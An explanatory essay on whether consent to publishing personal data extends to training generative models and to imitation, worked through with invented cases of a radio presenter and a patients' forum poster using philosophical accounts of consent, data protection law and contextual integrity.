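# Scope of consent when personal data trains generative models

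## Publishing, training and imitation as three different uses of personal data

Generative models learn patterns from data and produce new text, images, audio or video. Much of that data comes from people who agreed to something else, such as speaking on the radio, appearing in a photograph or letting strangers read what they wrote on a website. Developers later train models on this material, and some of those models can imitate the people in it. Whether the original agreement also covers training and imitation is a question about the scope of consent, meaning the actions that a given consent permits.

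The first of two invented cases concerns a radio presenter who has hosted a half-hour weekday programme on a regional station since 2009. Neither side mentioned AI when they signed the contract, which lets the station broadcast the programme and keep it in a public online archive. The archive now holds about 2,000 hours of the presenter's voice.

In the other case, a person posted about forty messages on a public patients' forum in 2014, describing life with Crohn's disease. The messages carry a username and no real name, but they mention a town, an employer and the date of an operation. The person stopped visiting years ago, but the forum is still online.

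Both people have put personal data on the web. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including a name, a voice or a face. The forum messages qualify even without a name, because a former colleague who read about the town, the employer and the operation could probably work out who wrote them.

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them or breach their rights. According to *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025), consent opens access to what would otherwise stay protected, and it can bind the parties to each other. The presenter's contract does both. It is much less clear what the forum poster permitted by pressing "post", and who received that permission.

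### How developers train a model

Training means adjusting a model's parameters on data, which must first be collected. Developers usually collect material from the open web by scraping, in which automated tools visit pages and copy what they find. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, divides scraping into four steps in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The developer decides what to collect, transfers it to storage, removes duplicates and stray page code, and arranges the rest in a usable format. A scraper with loose instructions follows every link it meets, so its operator may have little idea whose data it has gathered. The presenter's archive and the poster's messages could both end up in a dataset this way without anyone looking for them.

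The next step is pre-training, the long first stage of training. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". The training software gives the model a piece of data with part of it missing, compares the model's prediction with the real thing, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the prediction closer next time. In text, the missing part is usually the next word or word fragment. Suppose the poster wrote "the surgeon told me to stop smoking". Given the words up to "stop", the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The software then computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to "smoking". If *p* was 5 per cent, the penalty is about 3.0; at 50 per cent it would be 0.7. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, pre-training uses billions or trillions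 of examples and takes weeks or months.

Speech models learn in a similar way. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked with one called VoiceBox in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. Its training hides part of a recording, and the model has to fill the gap using the transcript and the audio on either side. A good filling matches the surrounding voice, so this trains VoiceBox to continue in whatever voice it is given.

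Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or by rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, points out that this additional data can also contain personal data. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. Each time someone types a request or uploads a clip, the model computes an output from its weights and that input. This step, called inference, does not change the weights.

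### What remains of one person's data

After training, the presenter's broadcasts remain in the station's archive and in the training dataset, unless the developer has deleted it. They have also left some trace in the weights, though not a copy. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships, though information from the dataset may remain "absorbed" in them.

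The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of text-to-speech models trained on more than 5 million hours of speech. The larger models have about 1.7 billion parameters, or roughly 340 for each hour of audio, which is far too few to store an hour of talk. If the dataset had included the presenter's whole archive, it would have made up one part in 2,500 of the total. Most speakers' recordings only very slightly shift such a model's general representation of how people sound.

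This is an average, and there are exceptions. Models sometimes retain specific training data that a user can extract, which is called memorisation. It matters most when somebody wants to withdraw. In any case, taking down the original page does not change the dataset or the model's weights.

### Three uses and three permissions

Publishing makes a person's words, voice or image available to an audience. Training uses that material to adjust a model's parameters. Imitation reproduces a recognisable person's voice, likeness or manner in a model's output, whether or not the model was trained on that person's data. Whether the person has given permission is a separate question for each use.

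| Use | The presenter | The forum poster |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | May the station broadcast the programme and keep it online? | May the forum show the messages to anyone who visits? |
| Training | May a developer train a speech model on the archive? | May a developer train a language model on the messages? |
| Imitation | May someone make a model speak new sentences in the presenter's voice? | May someone make a model write as this person? |

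Consent to publishing personal data does not cover training on it, and consent to training does not cover imitation. The EDPB draft states that people who put their data on an open web page have not thereby consented to scraping. Data can also be used for training without having been published, as in the draft's example of a company that fine-tunes a language model on the discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people.

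A model does not necessarily copy every voice it was trained on, and it can also copy others. Training and imitation are still harder to distinguish, because it seems natural to expect a model to copy exactly the voices it has learned from.

A model can train on a voice without ever reproducing it. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* lists ten models, five of which clone voices. The other five speak in preset voices or in new ones that the user describes in words. Someone whose recordings were among the 5 million hours of training speech will very likely never hear a voice like their own from these other five models. The developer decided which voices to offer, and could decide differently with the same training data.

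A model can also copy a voice that it never trained on. Kim and colleagues trained VoiceBox on 50,000 hours of English speech, then trained a second model from scratch without ten of the speakers. They gave both models short clips of those ten people and had them generate new sentences in the same voices. A separate program that compares voices scored the likeness at 0.708 for the full model and 0.687 for the second, while recordings of two different people typically score around 0.17. Leaving the speakers out therefore removed about 4 per cent of the likeness above that 0.17 baseline. People can also hear the likeness at a score near 0.7. Listeners who rated how closely recordings resembled the clips gave the full model's copies 4.44 on average and genuine recordings 3.89, though the second figure has a wide margin of error.

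The model can do this because it was trained to fill gaps in audio to match the surrounding voice. In use, it treats the clip as the surrounding audio and the new sentence as the gap. Qwen3-TTS can also work this way, using a clip and its transcript, or it can reduce the clip to a short numerical description of the speaker and generate speech from that. Both methods use the person's voice as input and leave the model's weights unchanged.

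Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, found much the same with another speech model, F5-TTS. Speakers from its training data scored 0.657, and speakers outside it scored 0.668. The two groups came from different collections of recordings, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign of an advantage for voices in the training data. Lee and colleagues think most requests to block a voice will come from people who were never in the training set, and methods that delete training data have nothing to delete for them.

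The clip can also be short, a tiny fraction of the presenter's 2,000-hour archive. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* advertises cloning from three seconds of audio, and *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives three to ten seconds as the usual requirement. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), likeness rose with the length of the clip up to about four seconds and then levelled off.

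These results are limited because likeness depends heavily on the kind of speech. When Lee and colleagues tried F5-TTS on actors performing emotions, its likeness score fell to 0.217. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on read, meeting, emotional and air-traffic-control speech, and found that the kind of speech explained four times more of the variation than the choice of system. A presenter reading a script into a studio microphone is probably close to the easiest target, while a person muttering in a meeting is safer.

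The other limit is that Kim and colleagues left out only ten speakers with about twenty minutes each, a little over three hours out of 50,000. Their experiment shows that one person's absence hardly matters, but not that a model could clone voices without training on anyone's recordings. The ability to copy a stranger comes from the recordings of thousands of other people, and if most of them had refused, there might be no such model. For the individual presenter, though, refusing training gives almost no protection against imitation.

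Training and imitation sometimes coincide. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. Such a model necessarily contains that person's data, and anyone who permits this training knows that its purpose is imitation.

Even clear permission to imitate someone does not settle what the copy may be made to say. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system on the understanding that it will narrate audiobooks. The same model could be used to make the actor's voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible, because nobody can foresee every output. The example shows only that consent to imitation needs to specify permitted uses. The actor can rule out politics without foreseeing any particular sentence.

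The forum poster has less to fear from imitation. Pistilli and Trevelin suggest, without testing it, that chatbots trained on Reddit, a large discussion site, may pick up the style of its most active members. Forty messages from 2014 give a model little to imitate. The poster is more likely to worry that a company has used their account of an illness in a way they never thought of, and that a model might reproduce some of it.

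### Opt-in, opt-out and four approaches

An opt-in rule forbids using a person's data unless they agree, while an opt-out rule allows it unless they refuse. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) write in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that opt-out means opt-in by default. Strictly, though, someone who has never heard of an opt-out has not consented, because consent is an act. The rule allows the use without their consent. The forum poster, who no longer visits the forum, is in that position under any opt-out scheme.

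Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI argue that people should be able to give or refuse permission at several points: when a developer trains a model, when a user asks it for an output, and when somebody distributes the result. They consider an opt-in to training alone all or nothing, since it gives the person no direct say over what the model later produces or for how long.

Four approaches to these questions recur in the debate. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is kept when information flows by the norms of the setting it came from. Data protection law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires the "controller", whoever decides why and how personal data are used, to have a legal basis, and consent is only one of these. Union contracts, such as those that the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA negotiates, set the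 terms on which a company may copy and use a performer's voice or likeness. Opt-out regimes let developers use material unless someone has refused, often through a machine-readable notice such as robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should avoid.

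## Working out what the original consent covered

In 2009 neither the presenter nor the station thought about AI. Whether their contract lets the station train a speech model on the archive is therefore a matter of interpretation, and philosophers disagree about what determines the correct interpretation. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, separates this question from the question of what consent is. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates it with a summer house whose owner agrees that a friend may stay there while the owner is away. The question is whether the friend may also bring a partner or a dog.

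### Intention, communication and evidence

On the view Dougherty calls the Mental Account, consent is a state of mind. It covers an action if the person consenting intends to release someone else from a duty not to do it. The case for this, which Dougherty sets out in the chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle*, is that deciding whether to consent is worth little to people who cannot also decide what they consent to. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend the idea that consent is an attitude. They accept that a promise must reach the other person to count as one, but think that consent can change what others may do before it is communicated.

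Under the Successful Communication Account, consent covers an action only if the person intends to permit it and the other party correctly understands this intention. The argument for this account is that people do not really control what others do unless the others act on the permission.

Dougherty rejects both views in favour of the Evidential Account, on which a person consents by deliberately expressing their will, either by giving permission or asking someone to do something. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) reproduces Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle, the rule for what this consent covers. For consent to cover an action, the person must have given it and not since revoked it. Both the available evidence and the evidence the other party would have after making all the enquiries they ought to make must sufficiently support the interpretation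 that the person meant their consent to apply to the action.

Conventions, earlier dealings and knowledge of the person can all be evidence of what the consent covered, as long as both sides must reasonably accept that they are relevant. How strong the evidence must be depends partly on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. Dougherty cares about evidence because people use consent to justify their actions to the person who gave it. If the owner complains about the dog, the friend can point to what the owner said.

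Mistakes are the main problem for the other two accounts. Suppose the owner says "please bring your dog", believing the dog is a golden retriever when it is a labrador. The owner intended to admit a retriever and perhaps privately wanted no labradors, but it seems clear that the labrador may come. Both accounts require an intention to permit the action, so neither can explain this.

### What the presenter permitted

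Under all three accounts, the presenter's actual contract did not include consent to training. The presenter had no intention about training, communicated nothing about it and left no evidence of permitting it. A presenter who signed while thinking "they can do whatever they like with the tapes" might have intended something wide enough to include training, but the station could rely on that unspoken thought only under the Mental Account.

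The verdicts differ once somebody raises the subject. Suppose the presenter privately decides to let the station train a model but tells nobody. Or suppose the presenter agrees in an email that nobody at the station has read. Or suppose the station asks plainly whether it may use the archive to train a synthetic voice, and the presenter skims the message, thinks it is about automatic subtitles and replies "yes, go ahead".

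| Does the consent cover training? | Mental Account | Successful Communication Account | Evidential Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract of 2009, with no mention of AI | No | No | No |
| Private decision to allow it | Yes | No | No |
| Permission in an unread email | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Yes" to a clear request that the presenter misread | No | No | Yes, unless the station ought to have checked |

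Under the Evidential Account, the unread email counts because, as Woodard explains, available evidence includes evidence the other party has not noticed. The misread request is less certain. A synthetic voice matters a good deal to someone who speaks for a living, so the station probably ought to make sure the presenter has understood, and a short phone call would uncover the mistake.

Ichikawa thinks Dougherty has confused consent with evidence of consent. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor cannot tell whether the patient means to accept a biopsy. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and becomes confident that the patient did mean to accept the biopsy, the Evidential Account implies that it now falls within the patient's consent, although the patient has done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa would rather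 distinguish the wrong of acting without consent from the wrong of being careless about whether one has it. Woodard objects on more practical grounds that people in a real dispute will struggle to settle it by weighing conventions, history, personality and stakes, because doing so is too demanding.

Ichikawa's distinction applies well to training data. At least where the use requires consent, a developer that scrapes data without asking anyone has been careless even towards people who would gladly have agreed. A station that can still contact the presenter has little excuse for relying on an interpretation of a 2009 contract instead of asking.

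### Consent as a limited waiver

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill describe consent as a way to waive particular obligations, prohibitions and rights. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the rule against cutting people open for one surgical team and one procedure. In *The Scope of Consent* (2018), Manson stresses that the patient's rights stay in place. Consent makes a limited exception for some people to do some things, so a patient who permits surgery on an ear hasn't permitted anyone to do anything to a leg.

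O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argued that people consent to an action under some description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to closely related descriptions or to the action's consequences. For example, someone can agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news.

Taken strictly, this would permit almost nothing, because every action has countless features that nobody mentions. Manson's example is a patient who lets a clinician take blood without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. The patient's ignorance does not matter, since no norm forbids Scottish syringes. The patient does have to understand and permit the needle going into their arm, because that would otherwise breach their rights.

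Anyone interpreting an old consent can therefore ask which norms the new use would breach without permission, and whether the person waived each of them. The presenter waived any objection to the station recording and broadcasting the programme, and to the public hearing it. The presenter gave that waiver to the station, so an outside developer that scrapes the archive cannot rely on the contract unless the presenter also allowed the station to pass the permission on.

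The forum poster's waiver is harder to define, because nobody needs permission to read a public page. By posting, the poster gave up any claim to keep the illness, the town or the operation private from visitors. Other patients may reply, quote a line in the thread and try out the advice. The poster gave up a good deal, but only to the kinds of use that forum readers make of a post.

Silence can count as tacit consent when, by convention, it expresses agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a patient who does not protest as a nurse approaches with a syringe. In 2014 no such convention connected posting on a patients' forum with training a model. Many people who post today know that developers scrape the web, but knowing about scraping is different from permitting it. O'Neill warns that people may fail to object because they have not noticed,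 cannot be bothered or fear the consequences of objecting.

### The argument from human learning

Many people argue that training needs no further permission because humans already learn freely from what others publish. A trainee who listens to a presenter every day picks up the presenter's pacing and way of closing an interview. A nursing student reads a patients' forum to learn what living with Crohn's disease is like. Neither asks permission, and it would be odd if they did. Training also picks up patterns, mostly without leaving a copy in the model, so it is fair to ask why a developer should need permission when the student does not.

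This argument does not show that the presenter or the poster consented to anything. The nursing student needs no consent because the poster has no right to stop strangers from learning from what they posted. If training is similar enough to the student's learning, it is permissible for the same reason, and the scope of the original consent does not matter.

The most obvious difference between human listening and model training is scale. Someone who listened for sixteen hours a day for eighty years would hear about 470,000 hours of sound, and the Qwen3-TTS speech models trained on more than ten times as much. A defender of the analogy can reply that learning from one broadcast wrongs nobody, and that learning from a million more does not change that. Each person also contributes a smaller share of a larger dataset.

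The reply works only if the large activity is the same sort of thing as the small one. Pistilli and Trevelin mention Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from social media and other sites and built a facial recognition tool for the police. Anybody could look at one of those photographs, but doing so would not let them identify every stranger in the street. Scale mattered because it produced a new power over the people in the photographs. A generative model that helps people write letters probably does not give its users a comparable power, but one that can repeat what a named person wrote about their illness might.

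Before training starts, the developer also copies the forum messages into a dataset, with every identifying detail. The student makes no such copy and will have forgotten most of those details by the following week. Even if learning from the messages is harmless, keeping a second copy of them needs its own justification.

Substitution is a more personal worry for the presenter, who may lose work to a synthetic voice. Hardly anyone would call it a wrong if a trainee who learned from the broadcasts later took the presenter's job. The obvious difference is that a model can read the news for every regional station at once, for very little money, while a trainee can take only one job and has to be paid.

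That is a serious harm, but individual consent is a poor remedy for it. A speech model trained without this one archive would compete with the presenter just as well. Presenters can limit substitution only if many of them refuse or bargain together. The objection is therefore a better argument for collective agreements than for asking each person separately.

The analogy with human learning gives developers only limited support for imitation. An impressionist can learn a presenter's voice from the radio and perform it on stage, but may not use it to impersonate the presenter in a call to the presenter's bank. People's freedom to learn has never included the freedom to use what they learn however they like. Defenders of training can accept this, since training and imitation are separate uses. Imitation is an objection to training only where the developer trains the model in order to imitate.

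### Whether training infringes any claim

The human-learning argument leads to the more general position that training infringes no claim of the person and so requires no consent. One could argue for this using Manson's syringe example. Consent is necessary only for actions that would otherwise breach a norm. If neither reading a public message nor working out which words tend to follow which breaches a norm, then the message's use in training is a fact about its later history that needs no more permission than the syringe's origin does.

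The *Informed Consent* entry compares two examinations that could each detect cancer. Examining a patient's testicles without consent is a serious wrong, but looking closely at a mole on the patient's cheek from across the desk may need no consent. The need for consent depends on what the doctor does to the patient, and defenders of training would say that computing statistics from published words is much more like looking than touching.

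This argument is strong when each person's contribution is small, the material is not sensitive and the model retains nothing recognisable. The presenter's archive in a dataset of 5 million hours nearly meets these conditions. Privacy advocates can accept this and still insist that people have a claim against strangers who compile and keep information about their health, even information they once published. The argument is much weaker for the forum messages, particularly if the model memorises any of them. In the EU it also conflicts with the GDPR's requirement for a legal basis.

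The disagreement matters for people who try to set conditions on their consent. Manson imagines a patient with a phobia of Scottish things who tells the clinician not to use a Scottish syringe. Such a syringe would otherwise have been acceptable, but the clinician may now not use one on this patient. The patient can impose this condition because the clinician needs the patient's permission to use a needle at all.

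The presenter is in the same position as the patient. The station needs the presenter's agreement to make the programme, so the presenter can refuse to record unless the station promises not to train on the recording. The poster can add "no AI training" to every message, but if training doesn't infringe any claim, that notice has no more moral force than a sign asking passers-by not to look at a house. The notice may still have legal force, and courtesy may be a reason to respect it. Manson notes that people ask before taking the seat next to someone on a train, though that person may have no right to refuse.

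### Whether unforeseeable outputs defeat consent

Even when a use needs consent and the developer asks for it, Pistilli and Trevelin doubt for three reasons that anyone could give a meaningful answer.

The audiobook actor could not foresee the outputs, which is one case of what Pistilli and Trevelin call the scope problem. People also often do not know that a developer has scraped their data, and they cannot foresee what others will infer from what they reveal. Pistilli and Trevelin cite the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. A father is said to have learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after Target sent her baby-product advertisements.

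The temporality problem is that people consent at one moment, but the effects of their consent continue. Traces of the data persist in the model, developers train the model further, and its outputs may become training data for other models. Pistilli and Trevelin call this "consent decay", because the original permission has less to do with what is happening at every step.

Their third problem, the autonomy trap, is that people who exercise their autonomy by consenting may lose some of it as a result. For example, someone who shares a financial history may help build a system that later refuses them a loan, and someone who shares recordings may help create a synthetic double that says things they would never say.

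The autonomy trap does not by itself make consent invalid. People can validly agree to things that leave them with fewer options, such as selling a house or signing an exclusive contract. Manson points out that consent can be valid even if the person later regrets it and would have refused had they known what would follow. A developer that hides a likely consequence has deceived the person, but this kind of deception is neither new nor specific to AI.

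Time is a better reason for caution. Manson imagines that someone agrees to a kiss, and the other person leaves the room and comes back twenty years later to claim it. Everyone understands that the consent had a time limit, though nobody stated one. Similarly, permission to train a model in 2026 does not obviously extend to every successor the company builds. The parties can deal with this by specifying which model or how many years the consent covers, but this does not solve the harder problem of removing data from a finished model.

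The remaining objection is that nobody can consent to outputs they cannot foresee. Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with biobanks, large stores of human samples and genetic data that are reused in many projects. Donors give blood before anyone has thought of most of these projects. Manson sees no problem here for consent itself, because all consent is broad in this sense. People who lend a camera, for example, do not know which photographs the borrower will take.

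Such consent is broad but still has limits. A customer who asks for five red apples lets the shopkeeper choose which ones, but has not asked for green ones. Biobank donors who agree to research have not agreed to the sale of their data, or to its use by the police or insurers. Manson adds that medical ethics usually requires *informed* consent, which obliges researchers to supply specific information, and that defending broad consent in itself does not settle whether they have supplied enough.

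*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* also sets a modest standard. For consent to be valid, the paper requires people to understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party is asking them to permit. On the third point, both sides must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. The presenter could meet this standard for "the station may train a model that reads traffic reports in your voice" without foreseeing each report. The standard would be harder to meet for "the station may use your recordings for AI", because the two sides could easily understand it differently.

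In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American people who live in the Grand Canyon. Members of the tribe were worried about their high rate of diabetes, but the consent form described the research more broadly, as studying the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia, and the work on migration contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. Members of the tribe sued. In 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 of them and returning the samples, so no court decided what the consent had covered.

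If the donors' intentions determine what they consented to, many of them permitted research on diabetes and little else. The form's wording gives some support for studying schizophrenia, which is both a behavioural and a medical disorder. On the Evidential Account, though, the form is only one piece of evidence. The conversations had been about diabetes, and English was a second language for many donors, so the researchers had good reason to check what people thought they were signing. Migration is not a disorder, so research on it falls outside the consent even on the widest reading of the form.

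The donors had not foreseen any particular experiment on diabetes either, but they objected only when the research moved to topics of a different kind, which mattered to them for different reasons. By the same test, a presenter who agrees to a synthetic voice for traffic reports has not agreed to its use in political advertisements.

### When accepting terms of service counts

Most people accept a website's terms without negotiating them, and those terms may include a sentence about AI. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) regards nearly all such consent as fictional. In the United States, companies commonly post a privacy notice, and the law treats people as consenting if they keep using the service or do not opt out. EU law requires a clear affirmative act, which Solove thinks is better but still inadequate.

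Hardly anyone reads the terms they agree to. Solove cites Yannis Bakos and colleagues, who found that one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement, and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who found that adding an "I agree" box raised readership by only 1 per cent. Reading the terms would not help much anyway. On his TeachPrivacy blog, Solove writes that after 25 years of studying privacy he still does not know enough to make thoughtful choices about it. To make such choices, he would have to question the engineers and examine the algorithms and their training data, and do the same for thousands of other organisations.

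Clicking to accept unread terms is weak support for consent to training on all three accounts of scope. The person who clicks has no intention about training and communicates none. The click is some evidence of agreement, but the company knows that almost nobody reads the terms, so it cannot honestly infer from the click that this user meant to permit training.

Companies can rightly reply that people who sign without reading are often making a sensible choice about their time, and that commerce would be impossible if every customer could later plead ignorance. This supports holding people to the sort of terms they would expect to find, but gives much less support to holding them to terms that would surprise them.

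Solove proposes a similar limit. He wants the law to recognise "murky consent", a weak licence between full consent and none. Companies that rely on it would have to obtain it by means that suit the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put people's interests before their own and avoid unreasonable risks. One of his examples is a company that wants to train algorithms on existing data. At present, it can often just add a sentence to its privacy notice. Under Solove's proposal, that sentence would not authorise the use if people could not reasonably expect it, even if they had clicked to accept the notice.

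The weakness of relying on reasonable expectations is that they change. Once every large website trains on its users' words, a company can argue that everyone should expect it, and so justify the practice by how common it is. Solove would presumably answer that he means an idealised standard of what is reasonable, and that the duties of loyalty and of avoiding unreasonable risk apply in any case. Courts and regulators would then have to decide what people ought to expect, with little guidance from what those people have said.

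Accepting terms can amount to real consent to training if the company asks about training separately, says what kind of model it will train and for what purpose, and lets people refuse without losing the service. Solove would still call much of this consent murky. He also warns that a recorded "yes" may embolden a company to do more with the data than it otherwise would.

Suppose a forum's terms in 2014 allowed it to "use content to improve our services", and the owners added "including by training AI models" in 2024. A user who posted under the 2014 terms and had stopped visiting by 2024 never saw the change and never accepted the new wording. The older wording may cover a better search function for the forum, but it does not cover a language model that another company trains and sells.

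## Testing whether training fits the setting in which the data were shared

People often pass on information about one another without asking, and much of this is acceptable. Teachers discuss pupils with their parents, and doctors report infectious diseases to public health officials. The presenter and the forum poster never consented to training, but that alone does not settle whether training on their data is wrong. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity provides a separate test, which compares a new use of information with the norms of the setting where people first shared it.

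### The five parameters of an information flow

Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) begins with surveillance in public, such as street cameras, loyalty cards and web tracking. These mostly collect things that somebody could already see, so the leading theories of privacy could not easily explain why anyone should object. Nissenbaum drew on Michael Walzer's political philosophy, which divides social life into "spheres" with different principles of justice. She argued that healthcare, education and friendship similarly have different norms about which information people may gather and how they may pass it on. Surveillance that breaks these norms violates privacy, even if it uncovers no secrets.

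Her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) developed the idea into a method. A context, in her sense, is a domain of social life with its own roles, activities and purposes, not a place. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) point out in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that a teaching hospital belongs to both healthcare and education.

Comparing a flow of information with the norms of its context requires specifying five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition on which the information passes from sender to recipient. For example, a patient describes symptoms to a doctor in confidence, and a tenant shows a landlord proof of income because the landlord requires it. Consent is one of many transmission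 principles, which also include confidentiality, sale, exchange and legal compulsion.

Changing only the transmission principle can make an acceptable flow of information unacceptable. Kumar and colleagues analysed interviews with 54 people about fitness trackers. The interviewees were mostly happy to tell a doctor how much they exercised if the doctor needed to know. Some were uneasy about the tracker sending much the same information straight to their medical file, and one found the "automatic aspect" odd. The doctor would still receive the information, but the patient would no longer choose when to share it or have the chance to explain it.

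Under Nissenbaum's theory, information that flows appropriately involves no loss of privacy. She rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy, or that every collection of data is a loss of privacy to be traded against some benefit. A developer can therefore accept the theory and still argue that training is an appropriate flow.

### Why public information stays protected

The fact that data were already public is not enough to justify scraping them, though developers often use this defence. Nissenbaum (2019) gives several examples of why in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. Ten people who each glance into a shopper's trolley on different days learn much less than one company that records every trip. People in the street can see who is looking at them but not who is watching through a camera, so the observation is no longer reciprocal. Putting court records online, when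 people once had to read them on paper in a courthouse, changes who receives them and on what conditions.

Calling information public describes only who can access it. Any visitor could always read the forum poster's messages, but visitors read a thread or two and leave. A developer copies all forty messages along with everyone else's, keeps them and uses them for a purpose unrelated to the conversation.

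A developer could reply that the open web has its own norms, and that automated copying was part of the setting from the start, since search engines were already copying forums in 2014 and patients kept posting. The reply has some force because human readers were never the only recipients. But a search engine copies a message in order to send people to the page, where they find it under its username and among the replies. A language model typically answers its user directly, without pointing to the forum. A norm that covers copying to help people find the page is weak support for copying for any purpose.

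The theory also applies to what a company infers from information it already has. Nissenbaum imagines a medical insurer that acquires a fitness company's data on weight, habits and step counts, and predicts who will develop heart disease. She argues that the norms for medical facts should govern the prediction, though the insurer may think it can treat it as freely as the step counts. She adds that there may be a case for stricter limits on the step counts too, because of what they reveal. By the same reasoning, the details that could together identify the forum poster fall under the norms about naming a patient, which are much stricter than those about mentioning a town.

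Nissenbaum admits that her theory of contextual integrity does not cover raw signals such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, because they have no topic and so no norm about a type of information applies to them. A model's weights present a similar difficulty, since no single parameter is about a topic such as Crohn's disease. The theory works better for the messages that go into the dataset and the text the model produces.

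### The two cases, parameter by parameter

The table assumes that a developer scrapes both the archive and the forum without asking anyone.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenter: original broadcast | The station | Listeners | The presenter | Programme talk in the presenter's own voice | Under a paid contract, open to anyone who tunes in |
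| Presenter: training | The station, through its online archive | The developer | The presenter | The same recordings, in bulk | Copied without asking or paying |
| Presenter: imitation | Whoever uses the voice model | Whoever hears the result | The presenter | The presenter's voice, speaking new sentences | At the user's request, with no say for the presenter |
| Poster: original messages | The poster | Other patients and visitors | The poster | Life with Crohn's disease, with a town, an employer and a date | Freely given under a username, in return for other patients' experience |
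| Poster: training | The forum's operator, through its website | The developer | The poster | The same messages, in bulk | Copied without notice, with nothing given in return |
| Poster: imitation | Whoever uses the language model | Whoever reads the result | The poster | Text in the poster's manner, perhaps with details of the illness | At the user's request, without the poster's knowledge |

For the presenter, training changes the recipient and the transmission principle. For the poster, it also changes the sender, because the poster chose to send the messages to the forum but has no part in sending them to the developer. Imitation changes every parameter except the subject.

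Nissenbaum's decision heuristic, which Kumar and colleagues reproduce from the 2010 book, has nine steps for turning such a comparison into a recommendation. In the first four steps, the analyst describes the new practice as a flow of information, identifies its context, names the subject, sender and recipient, and states the transmission principles. In the fifth, the analyst finds the entrenched norms, the settled rules that people in this context already follow, and notes where the new flow departs from them.

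Step 6 is a provisional verdict. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, list three possible results. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it (a "lacuna"), the analyst has to evaluate the practice itself. In step 7 the analyst asks who gains and loses, and how the practice affects power, freedom and fairness. In step 8 the analyst asks whether it serves or undermines the purposes of the context. In step 9 the analyst recommends accepting the practice, rejecting it or attaching conditions.

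A breach of ordinary norms may therefore still be justified. Kumar and colleagues give the passing of health data to public agencies during the COVID-19 pandemic as a possible example.

#### Training on the forum

The context is mutual support among patients. Its norms are that people describe their illness to others who have it or who care for someone who does, and can expect the same in return. A developer is not a fellow patient and has no experience to share in return. Training is therefore a provisional breach of these norms, subject to the assessment in steps 7 and 8 of whether it is justified.

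The developer and the model's future users gain from the messages. The poster risks being identified or having the model reproduce what they wrote, and has no practical way to find out whether either has happened. The effect on the forum may matter more. Nissenbaum defends medical confidentiality partly on the grounds that patients who fear disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. Forum members who expect companies to collect their posts could similarly leave out the personal details that make a post useful to others.

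Many people with Crohn's disease will never find this forum, and a model trained on patients' accounts may answer their questions well, which serves the forum's own purpose. This is a serious argument for allowing training on what patients report about symptoms, diets and recovery, but such training does not require the name of anybody's town or employer. The reasonable recommendation is to reject wholesale scraping but allow training if the developer approaches the forum first, tells its members and removes the identifying details.

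#### Training on the archive

The presenter's case depends on what the model is for. Local radio exists partly to inform its audience, and a speech recogniser that produces subtitles for deaf people would serve that purpose. Selling synthetic presenters to other stations does less to serve it, and shifts power from people who speak for a living to a company that paid them nothing.

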